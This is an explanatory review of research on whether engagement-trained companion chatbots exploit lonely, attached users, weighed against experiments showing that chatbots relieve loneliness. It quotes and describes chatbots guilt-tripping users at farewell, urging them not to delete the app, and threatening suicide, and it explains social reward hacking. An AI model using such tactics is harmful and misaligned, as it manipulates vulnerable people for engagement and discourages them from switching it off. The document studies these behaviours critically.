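# Loneliness, attachment and anthropomorphism as openings for manipulation by AI chatbots

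## Loneliness, attachment, mind attribution and simulated users

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant. General assistants such as ChatGPT are meant mostly for information and work, but people also talk to them about their private lives. Some users are lonely, some grow attached to the chatbot, and some come to believe that it has a mind. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot trained to hold attention will learn to exploit these users, and about whether its companionship is good for them.

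*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example of a user who ends a conversation by writing, "It's time for me to head out." The companion replies, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A needier reply in the study reads, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" For comparison, the researchers also used a plain goodbye that wishes the user a calm and peaceful day.

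A user who reads the needy message may stay out of loneliness, because they have nobody else to talk to that evening and want company. They may also stay because they believe that something at the other end will suffer if they go, which is mind attribution. Another possible reason is attachment, where they are fond of this particular companion and dislike parting from it. A fourth is emotional dependence, where they have come to rely on it to calm down at night and find it hard to manage without. All four can apply to the same person, but they need not, and researchers measure them with different questions.

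### A need, a belief, a bond and a pattern of use

Loneliness is the felt gap between the social contact a person has and the contact they want. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Measuring loneliness* (2018), uses a similar definition and warns against confusing loneliness with isolation, which is how often someone is alone. The two overlap less than one might expect. Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004), in *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, compared the loneliness scores of 2,182 older Americans with facts such as their marital status and whom they lived with. No single fact accounted for more than 5 percent of the variation in loneliness.

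Researchers usually measure loneliness with the revised UCLA Loneliness Scale. Respondents rate how often each of 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship", applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Half of the statements are positive, such as having people to turn to, and researchers reverse the scores for those before adding up the total. For telephone surveys, Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. In a second sample, of 229 people in the Chicago area, the short version correlated with the full one at 0.82. Neither version contains the word "lonely", which helps with respondents who would rather not admit to being lonely.

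A person with a high loneliness score may not be looking for company. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. They measured the desire to connect, with statements such as "I want or need company right now," separately from loneliness because earlier research suggests that people who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and withdraw.

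Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Mind attribution is the part of it that concerns thought, feeling and consciousness. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, follow a common division of perceived minds into agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure). The division matters when a user says goodbye, because someone who sees a chatbot as highly competent but without feelings has no reason to think that leaving will hurt it. Freire and colleagues also describe the ELIZA effect, in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. The effect is named after an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, and it may occur even when users know they are talking to a computer.

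Some scales measure a general tendency to see minds in things. The best known is a 15-item questionnaire that the psychologists Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley published in 2010. One item, as listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), is "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" Other items are similar questions about fish, mountains and the wind. Guingrich and Graziano instead asked about a specific chatbot, having participants rate from 1 to 7 their agreement with the statement "The Replika chatbot has consciousness of itself."

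Even that wording is ambiguous, because someone can have a strong impression that an AI has a mind without believing that it does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people in the UK, who were asked both how conscious AI assistants *seem* and whether they actually *are* conscious. Answers to the first question correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with answers about what AI really is or feels.

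Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to the chatbot and minds losing it. Kirk and colleagues measured it mainly through separation distress, the sadness or unease a person feels when contact ends. Each week participants rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Because people may not report such feelings accurately, the researchers also let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the study.

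Emotional dependence goes further, in that the person needs the chatbot to manage their feelings and finds it hard to do without. One answer on one day cannot establish this. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much people liked the chatbot and how much they wanted it over a month, and measured wanting by separation distress. They treated a rise in a person's wanting alongside a fall in their liking as a signal that dependence was forming. This pattern is not enough for a diagnosis, but it distinguishes dependence from ordinary fondness, where wanting and liking rise together.

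In practice the four do not always occur together. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes users who have relationships with chatbots while denying that the chatbots have "real" human qualities. Someone could also think that their assistant is probably conscious but use it only for spreadsheets. And many people try a chatbot for company without forming a bond. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey by the researcher Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80 percent of Americans and Britons aged 18 to 34 had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Under 10 percent of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate.

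### Policy, reward and simulated users

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule that determines what to say in each situation. Here the policy is the trained chatbot. It uses the conversation so far to assign a probability to every possible reply, then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

A *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. It may come from a user's thumbs-up, from paid raters who compare two replies, or from a second model that predicts those raters' preferences. Kirk and colleagues note that developers typically train chatbots to win people's approval in brief, isolated interactions, although people then use them for months.

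An *engagement metric* measures how much people use a product, in messages, minutes or return visits. It affects a chatbot's behaviour only when a developer uses it as the reward in training, or compares several versions and keeps the one that scores highest. "Engagement-optimized" covers both practices, as well as training or selection for immediate user approval.

*Reinforcement learning* is the procedure that connects policy and reward. The policy produces replies, each reply earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that replies with higher rewards become more probable. Take a companion that answers a farewell with a plain goodbye 95 percent of the time and with a "one more thing" hook 5 percent of the time. Say that the plain goodbye brings 0.2 further messages on average and the hook 1.5 (the numbers are invented). If the reward is the count of further messages, the policy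 earns on average

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.265.

A chatbot that split evenly between the hook and the plain goodbye would get an average reward of 0.85, and one that always used the hook would get 1.5, so training pushes towards the hook. The calculation includes neither the user's wish to leave nor any intention on the chatbot's part. If the reward were, for example, the user's rating of the conversation the next morning, the same algorithm might well learn to use the plain goodbye.

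All this takes a great many conversations. Recruiting real people is slow and expensive, and they would be exposed to any harmful replies a policy tries out. Developers therefore often use a *simulated user*, a program (usually another language model) that plays the human. It can hold thousands of conversations overnight without exposing anyone to harmful replies. A standard simulated user comes with a task, a persona and a rule for judging the replies. For example, the task might be to change a flight, the persona an impatient traveller, and the rule to give a good mark if the booking ends up correct.

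De Freitas and colleagues used a simulated user to study companion apps. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to act as a human chatting with an AI companion, write naturally and concisely, and ask follow-up questions. After four exchanges the program sent a farewell, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply by hand. This method gave them scale and control, and it suited their aim of finding out what the apps send. However, each conversation started from a new account or a fresh chat, so the simulated user had none of the shared history with the companion that a person might miss.

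### What counts as manipulation

Here, manipulation means influence that exploits a weakness instead of giving reasons. De Freitas and colleagues define it more narrowly for their own setting, as an attempt to override a user's signalled wish to leave with a message that invokes a specific emotion and exploits emotional vulnerability. The broader definition also covers manipulation in the middle of a conversation or over several months.

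A warm tone does not by itself pressure the user. The plain goodbye in the study is warm and lets the user go. Persuasion tries to influence the user with considerations they can examine and reject. For example, a chatbot might persuade a departing user to stay by reminding them of the job application they meant to finish tonight. "Please don't leave, I need you!" gives the user no such consideration and relies on guilt or their reluctance to lose company.

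The boundaries are less clear than these examples suggest. A user who believes that the chatbot has feelings will accept "I need you" as a good reason, despite the lack of good evidence for it, so mind attribution can make manipulation look like persuasion to the user. The "one more thing" hook is informative if the chatbot has something useful to add, but otherwise it exploits the user's curiosity. Months of sincere-sounding warmth may not be manipulative in themselves and still build the attachment that a later message exploits.

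The definition does not require intent. It concerns how the influence works, which one can examine in a policy without first deciding whether the policy has intentions.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates vary widely, mainly because the surveys ask about different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports from the same survey that 10 percent of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4 percent, or more than ten million people, for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

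Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) gives a much higher figure than Pew. It found that 27 percent of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A third of that group, or about 9 percent of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend. The 27 percent also includes entertainment and relationship advice, according to *Elon research on Americans' use of AI companions*. This probably explains much of the difference from Pew's figures.

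Kirk and colleagues asked 2,028 adults in Britain, chosen to match the census, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. A third had done so in the past year, 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Occasional use is therefore common, but regular use and feeling a bond with an AI are each limited to roughly a tenth of adults or fewer.

Most of this happens outside companion apps. Kirk and colleagues put the use of AI designed for companionship at 5 percent, against 68 percent for general-purpose AI. The Pew survey, which covers chatbot use of every kind, found a similar pattern, with 44 percent of US adults using ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer using Character.AI. Evidence from companion apps, including that of De Freitas and colleagues, therefore comes from products where attachment seems most likely but which only a minority of the people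 concerned use.

### Where the two sides divide

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 39 percent of Americans said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent said that they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Whether chatbots do more to hurt or help these people depends on four questions of fact, which an opinion survey cannot answer.

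1. Do loneliness and mind attribution make a person easier to influence? If they do not, engagement training has no special opening in lonely users or in those who see a mind in the chatbot.
2. Does repeated use build dependence without benefit, or do people get the company they came for?
3. Do engagement-driven chatbots already exploit attachment, or is that still a prediction about what training could produce?
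4. Can developers detect such behaviour and limit it, using simulated users before release and measurements of real use afterwards?

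## The case that engagement training will exploit attachment

Researchers who expect engagement training to exploit attachment need not assume that a company wants to harm lonely people, or that a chatbot wants anything at all. Their argument runs like this:

1. Training makes a chatbot produce more of whatever raises its reward.
2. Attached users stay longer, return more often and give warmer ratings, so they bring in more reward than other users.
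3. A chatbot's replies affect how attached its users become.
4. Training will therefore favour replies that create attachment and replies that make use of it.

In the farewell calculation above, only the chatbot changed. According to the argument about attachment, the user changes too, and a policy can earn more reward by changing the user.

### Why it can pay to change the user

Training methods usually treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They gave each person a cognitive state, written θ, which covers the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges the system. The system's actions can change θ. If the reward at every step comes from the person as they are at that step, as with clicks on recommended videos, training maximizes a sum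 which, slightly simplified, is

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, and R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives. By the third term, the first two actions have already influenced the person giving the score.

Their example is a man named Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and it gains 100 points each time it shows him another. After three steps the system is 100 points up. By this measure the best policy is to convert him, although the original Bob would have objected.

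Attachment can follow the same pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary user sends 10 messages a day and an attached one sends 14, but that the personal talk which builds the bond puts the user off at first, losing 20 messages in total. Building the bond then results in 8 fewer messages over three days but 100 more over thirty.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple case, with two cognitive states and a predictable, one-way switch between them. If the changed person yields a clearly higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person can, every optimal policy causes the switch once the planning horizon is long enough. The size of the initial loss of reward does not matter, because it happens only once. Real attachment fits this case less neatly, since it can fade and some users leave before it forms.

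Chatbot training often scores single replies or short conversations, which leaves little time to build a bond and exploit it, but some incentive to do so remains. Flattery can raise the score within one turn because the reply has already affected the rater by the time they score it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) argues that if sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, raises immediate satisfaction, then training on satisfaction moves a model towards it. A company can also select for attachment that builds over a month if it compares several versions of its chatbot and keeps the one with the most users at the end of that month, even if each version learned from single replies.

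### What a bond is worth to the reward

Some of the evidence that attached users bring in more reward is weaker than it looks. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spent about four times as long with Character.AI's companions as with ChatGPT. Some of that gap must come from the activity, since acting out a story takes longer than looking up a recipe. The UK trials by Kirk and colleagues are stronger evidence because they randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of one model. People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable, but no more helpful. A developer who trained on likeability would therefore tend to get a more relationship-seeking chatbot, but not a more useful one.

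There is also evidence that chatbots behave in ways that build bonds. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps had posted on Reddit as screenshots, using software to label the emotions in each message. The chatbots closely mirrored users' emotions and answered affirmingly, which helps create closeness between people. But users post the exchanges that strike them, typically about five turns long, so the screenshots are weak evidence about ordinary use and cannot show that mirroring made anyone attached. The UK trials come closer to showing that a chatbot's behaviour can cause attachment, because the relationship-seeking versions raised separation distress.

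Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had asked her Replika companion whether she would still be single at college and die alone with her cats. It replied that she would meet many people, "and you have me." She said this remark made the companion seem less like a tool and more like a person. When she later decided to delete the app because she no longer needed the support, the companion's farewell drew on the bond that the remark had helped to create, and made her doubt the decision.

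Companies can make money from a user's attachment to a chatbot. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found three with levels for the user's "relationship". In one of them, Paradot, users earn relationship points. A participant in the study by Chen and Hiniker described a companion that would get angry and block her. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, meaning interface designs that exploit the impulse to build and tend relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Designers create the points and message limits, so these features don't show what a chatbot would learn in training. But they give a company a reason to reward a chatbot for whatever keeps users attached.

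The cause of any particular clingy reply is harder to identify. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that training for engagement could produce jealous and anxious behaviour, but that the wish to make companions believable could too. In the most alarming case that Chen and Hiniker report, a companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up. Another user had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role alone rather than from engagement training.

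### Social reward hacking and socioaffective alignment

In AI safety, reward hacking means that a system increases its reward in a way its designers did not intend. A common example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. Kirk and colleagues combine this idea with social engineering, in which fraudsters win people's trust to get their money or data. They define *social reward hacking* as an AI's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that puts short-term rewards ahead of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings.

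Their examples include flattery that results from training for approval, and Replika chatbots that have urged users not to delete the app. They connect this with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. A chatbot can weaken that ability even without pleading, because users who would grieve for it are unlikely to switch it off.

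Social reward hacking can differ from romance fraud in intent. A romance fraudster knowingly deceives the victim, who can in principle find them out. Social reward hacking may involve no plan by the company, the chatbot or the user, and Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying in that case, because there is no attacker to guard against. Some developers, though, are open about the appeal of attachment. Kirk and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking, of a product that is always there and never criticizes, "how can you not fall in love with that?"

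*Socioaffective alignment* is their name for the wider task of aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for the social and emotional influence that the two have on each other. Alignment research usually distinguishes what a person wants (the reward function) from the person's feedback on whether the system delivers it (the reward signal). A relationship can change both. For example, someone might download a chatbot to practise for job interviews and at first find its affectionate digressions annoying. Three months later, they might be fond of it, prefer the digressions to the practice, and judge its interview advice more leniently. They would then sincerely give it higher ratings, even though their interviews were no better.

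Holding the chatbot to what the user wanted at the start, to avoid this, can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of a user named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either allowed influence the person might not want or was so cautious that, in many cases, the system could do nothing.

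Critics of engagement training face the same difficulty. Friends, teachers and spouses also change what people want, and a user who has come to value a chatbot companion may be right to value it. A critic who calls the change exploitation has to show, beyond heavier use, that the user is worse off or would object on learning how the change came about.

### Attachment and caregiving

Most discussion of attachment to chatbots concerns what users get from them, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) also considers what users feel they owe the chatbots. It draws on attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and the adults who look after them. In this theory, an attachment system motivates people to seek comfort and protection when they are distressed, and a caregiving system motivates them to offer both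 when someone else appears distressed.

De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four of the usual signs of attachment. They keep the companion close, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and use it as a secure base from which to deal with the rest of their lives. He considers the evidence for the secure base the most tentative. He also expects these bonds to be unusually strong, because a companion both responds to the user, unlike a celebrity, and is available at any hour, unlike a friend.

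A chatbot activates the user's caregiving system by simulating distress. A message such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" presents the companion as the one in need rather than comforting the user. An attached user who leaves after such a message gives up a source of comfort and also abandons a figure that seems to need them.

The interviews by Chen and Hiniker contain several such moments. A student told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying, and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation moved from his tiredness to its supposed fears. Another participant told her companion every morning that she loved him. He kept asking whether she meant it, and she kept swearing that she did.

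Users have to imagine more to care for a chatbot than to be comforted by it. People can become attached to objects, which do not seem to feel anything, but a plea for care depends on the user attributing experience, the capacity to feel, to the chatbot. The woman who kept swearing her love said that a companion may be afraid of being ignored, and may feel alive only while talking with the user. Perhaps users do not need to firmly believe that the chatbot has feelings. The woman whose companion threatened suicide said that it scared her even though it was not a real person. However, a threat of suicide can frighten people without making them feel responsible.

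There is little direct evidence so far that caregiving keeps people in conversations. In the one-off chats that De Freitas and colleagues ran, guilt did not explain why people stayed after a manipulative farewell. The researchers had thought this might happen, since guilt usually depends on an existing relationship. De Freitas predicts that raising people's attachment should make pleas for care more effective. Researchers could test this by raising attachment in half of their participants, through personalization, repeated conversations or mutual self-disclosure, then giving some people in each half a needy farewell and others a neutral one. The needy farewell should add more time among participants whose attachment was raised. Adding the same few minutes in both halves would count against the prediction.

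His other prediction concerns people who see less of friends and family as they use a companion chatbot more. The usual explanations for this withdrawal are that the chatbot satisfies their need for company or spares them the unpredictability of other people. De Freitas suggests that they may be giving the chatbot care that would otherwise go to people. If he is right, feeling responsible for the chatbot and guilty about leaving it should account for part of the link between use and withdrawal, even after researchers control for comfort-seeking. He thinks older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after. Neither test varies how much participants see the chatbot as having a mind, so researchers would need a separate experiment to study the effect of that perception.

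### Clinginess repels people

Many people find a needy chatbot unpleasant. Participants in one of the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues later complained on Reddit that the chatbot was "clingy" and "possessive", and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. If such behaviour drives users away, engagement training ought to remove it.

Training would remove only the excess neediness, however. The Reddit complaints suggest that engagement falls when a chatbot's replies are very needy. But training favors whatever level of neediness produces the most engagement, and that level is zero only if even slight neediness loses more engagement than it gains. The evidence suggests that the peak is somewhere in between. In the UK trials by Kirk and colleagues, appeal and attachment were both highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions. In the farewell experiments,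 the "one more thing" hook kept people in the conversation longest without making them measurably more inclined to quit, so engagement training might well remove pleas like "Please don't leave" but keep the hook.

Users also differ in what they tolerate. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed left a possessive companion. Another disliked her companion's jealousy but stayed, and began calling her real boyfriend "my boy best friend" when she talked to it. A policy that adapts to each user could produce a reserved companion for the first woman and a jealous one for the second, and keep both as users.

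Still, the amount of warmth that people tolerate may also be harmless. The objection is therefore a good one against the prediction that companions will grow ever more possessive, but much weaker against tactics that users hardly notice.

### Companies want lasting customers

A company that hopes to keep its customers for years has a reason not to harm them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) makes this case from the company's side, telling users that "Our goals are aligned with yours." OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful.

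Carroll and colleagues give this some theoretical support. In one of their examples, a recommender system that looks only one step ahead always shows clickbait, because clickbait gets the most immediate clicks. A system that plans further ahead avoids clickbait, because it makes users lose faith in the recommendations. They note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason.

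But a longer horizon helps only when the harm eventually lowers the reward, as when users disappointed by clickbait click less. A person who depends on a chatbot, and sees less of their friends as a result, may return every day and will look like a satisfied customer in the company's figures. The longer horizon also gives a slowly built bond time to increase the reward, as in the thirty-day calculation above. People may return because a product is useful or because it is hard to leave, and a company can tell which only by measuring something else, such as how its users are doing or how easily they can stop.

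Some companies may have few long-term customers to protect. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have very long sessions but lose a large share of their users over time. If most users leave within months, a harm that takes a year to appear costs the company little, while anything that keeps them longer brings in money now.

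## The case that companion chatbots serve lonely people

People who defend companion chatbots argue that the chatbots relieve loneliness, and that most users know they are talking to a program and fit it around their human relationships. They see nothing wrong with becoming attached to something helpful, and they argue that calling lonely adults vulnerable denies them a choice that is theirs to make. The claim about loneliness has the best evidence, because researchers have tested it in randomized experiments.

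### Experiments on loneliness

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, ran four experiments with Jessie, a chatbot they built on OpenAI's models. Replika's chief executive and investors had told them that people used the app because they were lonely, and that it helped. Earlier studies had mostly questioned existing users, a method that cannot separate an app's effects from differences in who chooses to use it.

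In the first experiment, run in April 2023, people recruited online spent 15 minutes in one of five ways. Before and after, they answered the three-question version of the UCLA loneliness scale, here scored out of 100.

| How they spent the 15 minutes | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 34 | 27 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was human | 32 | 43 | 33 |
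| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38 | 31 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 32 | 29 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41 | 46 |

Loneliness fell significantly after all three kinds of conversation and rose significantly among people who did nothing. The small fall after watching YouTube was not statistically significant. People who knew they were talking to an AI also felt less lonely, so the relief does not depend on deception. They felt less lonely afterwards than they had expected to, which suggests that some people who would benefit never try a companion chatbot.

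The comparison with a human is less reliable. The human was a stranger, another online worker paid to take part. With about 50 people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate difference. The groups were small partly because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for their answers to a confusing check question. The results held when the researchers included them.

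The second experiment lasted a week. Of those who completed it, 314 people chatted with Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and a control group of 362 only answered the loneliness questions. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, and the drop was significant on all seven days. After their chats, the Jessie group were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was significant on four days. More people dropped out of the Jessie group (23 percent) than the control group (14 percent), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

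In the third experiment, the researchers looked for the cause of the relief by giving each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4: the companion, an assistant instructed to be formal and stick to the task, or a limited bot that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the limited bot.

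The researchers expected *feeling heard* to explain the difference, meaning the sense that someone understands what you say and receives it with attention, empathy and respect. Participants rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and their ratings averaged 71 out of 100 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through another factor, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the companion's advantage as how competently it kept up the conversation.

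This is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason. After the chat, participants rated both their loneliness and how heard they felt, so a good mood may have improved both ratings. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), does rule out distraction alone and talking about oneself alone as simpler explanations.

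Asking people about loneliness beforehand might also prompt them to report an improvement, so in their fourth experiment De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people only after the session. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those given the limited bot.

### What fifteen minutes or a week can show

A single session can show that a chatbot makes people feel less lonely straight afterwards, but not how long the relief lasts. In the week-long experiment, chatbot users came to their daily chat with an average loneliness score of 36.6. The control group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The chatbot users therefore seem to have been about as lonely before each new chat as people who had no chatbot. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found the daily questions themselves caring.

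The relief thus came from each conversation and does not appear to have built up over time. Defenders can accept this, because a phone call to a friend may also help only for an evening, and people still value the call.

The effects were also small by the usual standards of psychology, at roughly a fifth to a third of a standard deviation in the comparisons of loneliness before and after a chat. However, the researchers did not select people for being lonely, so many participants had little room to improve. The experiments don't show how much a companion would help someone who has been lonely for years.

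UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial with a less favourable result. Some students talked to a chatbot, some texted a first-year student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Students reported less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end of the two weeks. One of the researchers suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot does not let them do. That explanation may not hold for companion apps, where some users feel they are looking after the chatbot.

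The two sets of results are compatible if a chatbot briefly lifts people's mood without changing how they feel about their relationships in general. De Freitas and colleagues limit their conclusion to a day and a week. Over longer periods, using chatbots for company may make loneliness worse, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*.

### What users say about their companions

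Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users, half of ChatGPT and half of Replika, and interviewed 30. People used the two products in overlapping ways, and some used Replika as a writing assistant or ChatGPT as a confidant. Users of both liked the chatbots' human qualities, such as emotional and personal replies, as well as qualities that no friend has, including constant availability and unlimited tolerance.

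Many users were deeply attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person, a position that Manoli and colleagues call *bounded personhood*. This was not always comfortable, and some struggled to reconcile the relationship with what other people consider normal.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, found a similar combination among 467 adults in the US and UK who talk to AI socially. They grouped people by their answers to questions on topics such as how useful the AI was, how close they felt to it and whether it could feel. The five groups ranged from people who treated the AI as a tool to people with an intimate bond. Deep companionship did not require believing that the AI had a mind, and it went together with practical use rather than replacing it.

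People in the more intimate groups felt considerably more cared for and connected in the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. The survey was taken at one moment, so it cannot show why. The bond may do little for loneliness in general, or it may attract lonelier people and then help them.

The most enthusiastic accounts come from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of its posts. In one, a user announces her engagement to a chatbot called Kasper after five months of dating. Kasper chose a ring from photos she had sent. Users often had not been looking for a partner and grew attached while using a chatbot for practical tasks. They reported less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health. Few described harm, although some acknowledged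 emotional dependency and others grieved when an update changed their companion.

These accounts show that some people value their companions and can explain why, but not how common such experiences are. Manoli and colleagues recruited only people who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. That excludes anyone who quit early, including people who stopped because it made them feel worse. The Reddit posts were the top-ranked ones in a community that exists to support these relationships, and they lacked information on the posters' age, sex or background. Neither sample includes users' friends and partners, who may notice that a user is withdrawing when the user does not.

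The Reddit community also bans discussion of AI sentience because moderators find that it derails conversations. Its posts are therefore a poor guide to whether members believe their companion has a mind. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a language model classify the posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately, so precise figures from the analysis deserve little weight.

There is less evidence that users fit chatbots around their human relationships. This is plausible for most people, since few adults use AI for company or support every day, but less so for people who have few relationships to begin with. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes research in which intense chatbot use among people with small social networks was associated with lower well-being, most strongly when they mainly wanted companionship.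 They may have turned to the chatbot because they already felt bad, but they are also the people for whom a companion is most likely to take the place of friends.

### Attachment and addiction in the strict sense

Words like "attached" and "addicted" can make heavy chatbot use sound like a disorder. A team led by Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University, and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University reviewed 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots to examine whether the research justifies these terms. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, they concluded that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

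Attachment in the classic sense requires all four signs described earlier: closeness, comfort, a secure base and distress at separation. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance does not by itself meet either definition, and neither does liking it or using it often.

De Freitas, by contrast, sees all four signs in users of companion apps. But a study can easily find one sign without the others. One of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, found that 90 percent felt moderate to high social support from it. That suggests Replika was a source of comfort, but a person can get comfort from a chatbot without being distressed when it is gone.

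The review also has limits. The team had lost the records of its original database search, so it rechecked every study against published sources, dropped two and added one. The resulting set is not exhaustive, and it combines studies of physical robots and scripted chatbots with studies of modern language models. The team concluded that researchers have not demonstrated addiction, but this does not show that users are in control.

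Other reviews are similarly cautious. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis, and that researchers have borrowed criteria from other behavioural addictions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Some researchers do use the term addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", but acknowledge that the phenomenon is still poorly understood.

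Defenders are therefore right that most attachment to chatbots should not count as an illness. But attachment can still leave a user open to manipulation. If a user wants to be near a companion and minds losing it, a needy farewell can exploit those feelings, even if the user does not rely on the companion as a secure base and is not addicted to it.

### The choice of a lonely adult

De Freitas and colleagues cite estimates of chronic loneliness in the US that range from 30 to 60 percent. If loneliness made people unfit to choose their own company, at least 30 percent of the population would need supervision. It is hard to see what mistake a widow makes by talking to Replika at night if she knows that it is software, finds the evenings easier with it, and has nobody she would rather call at that hour.

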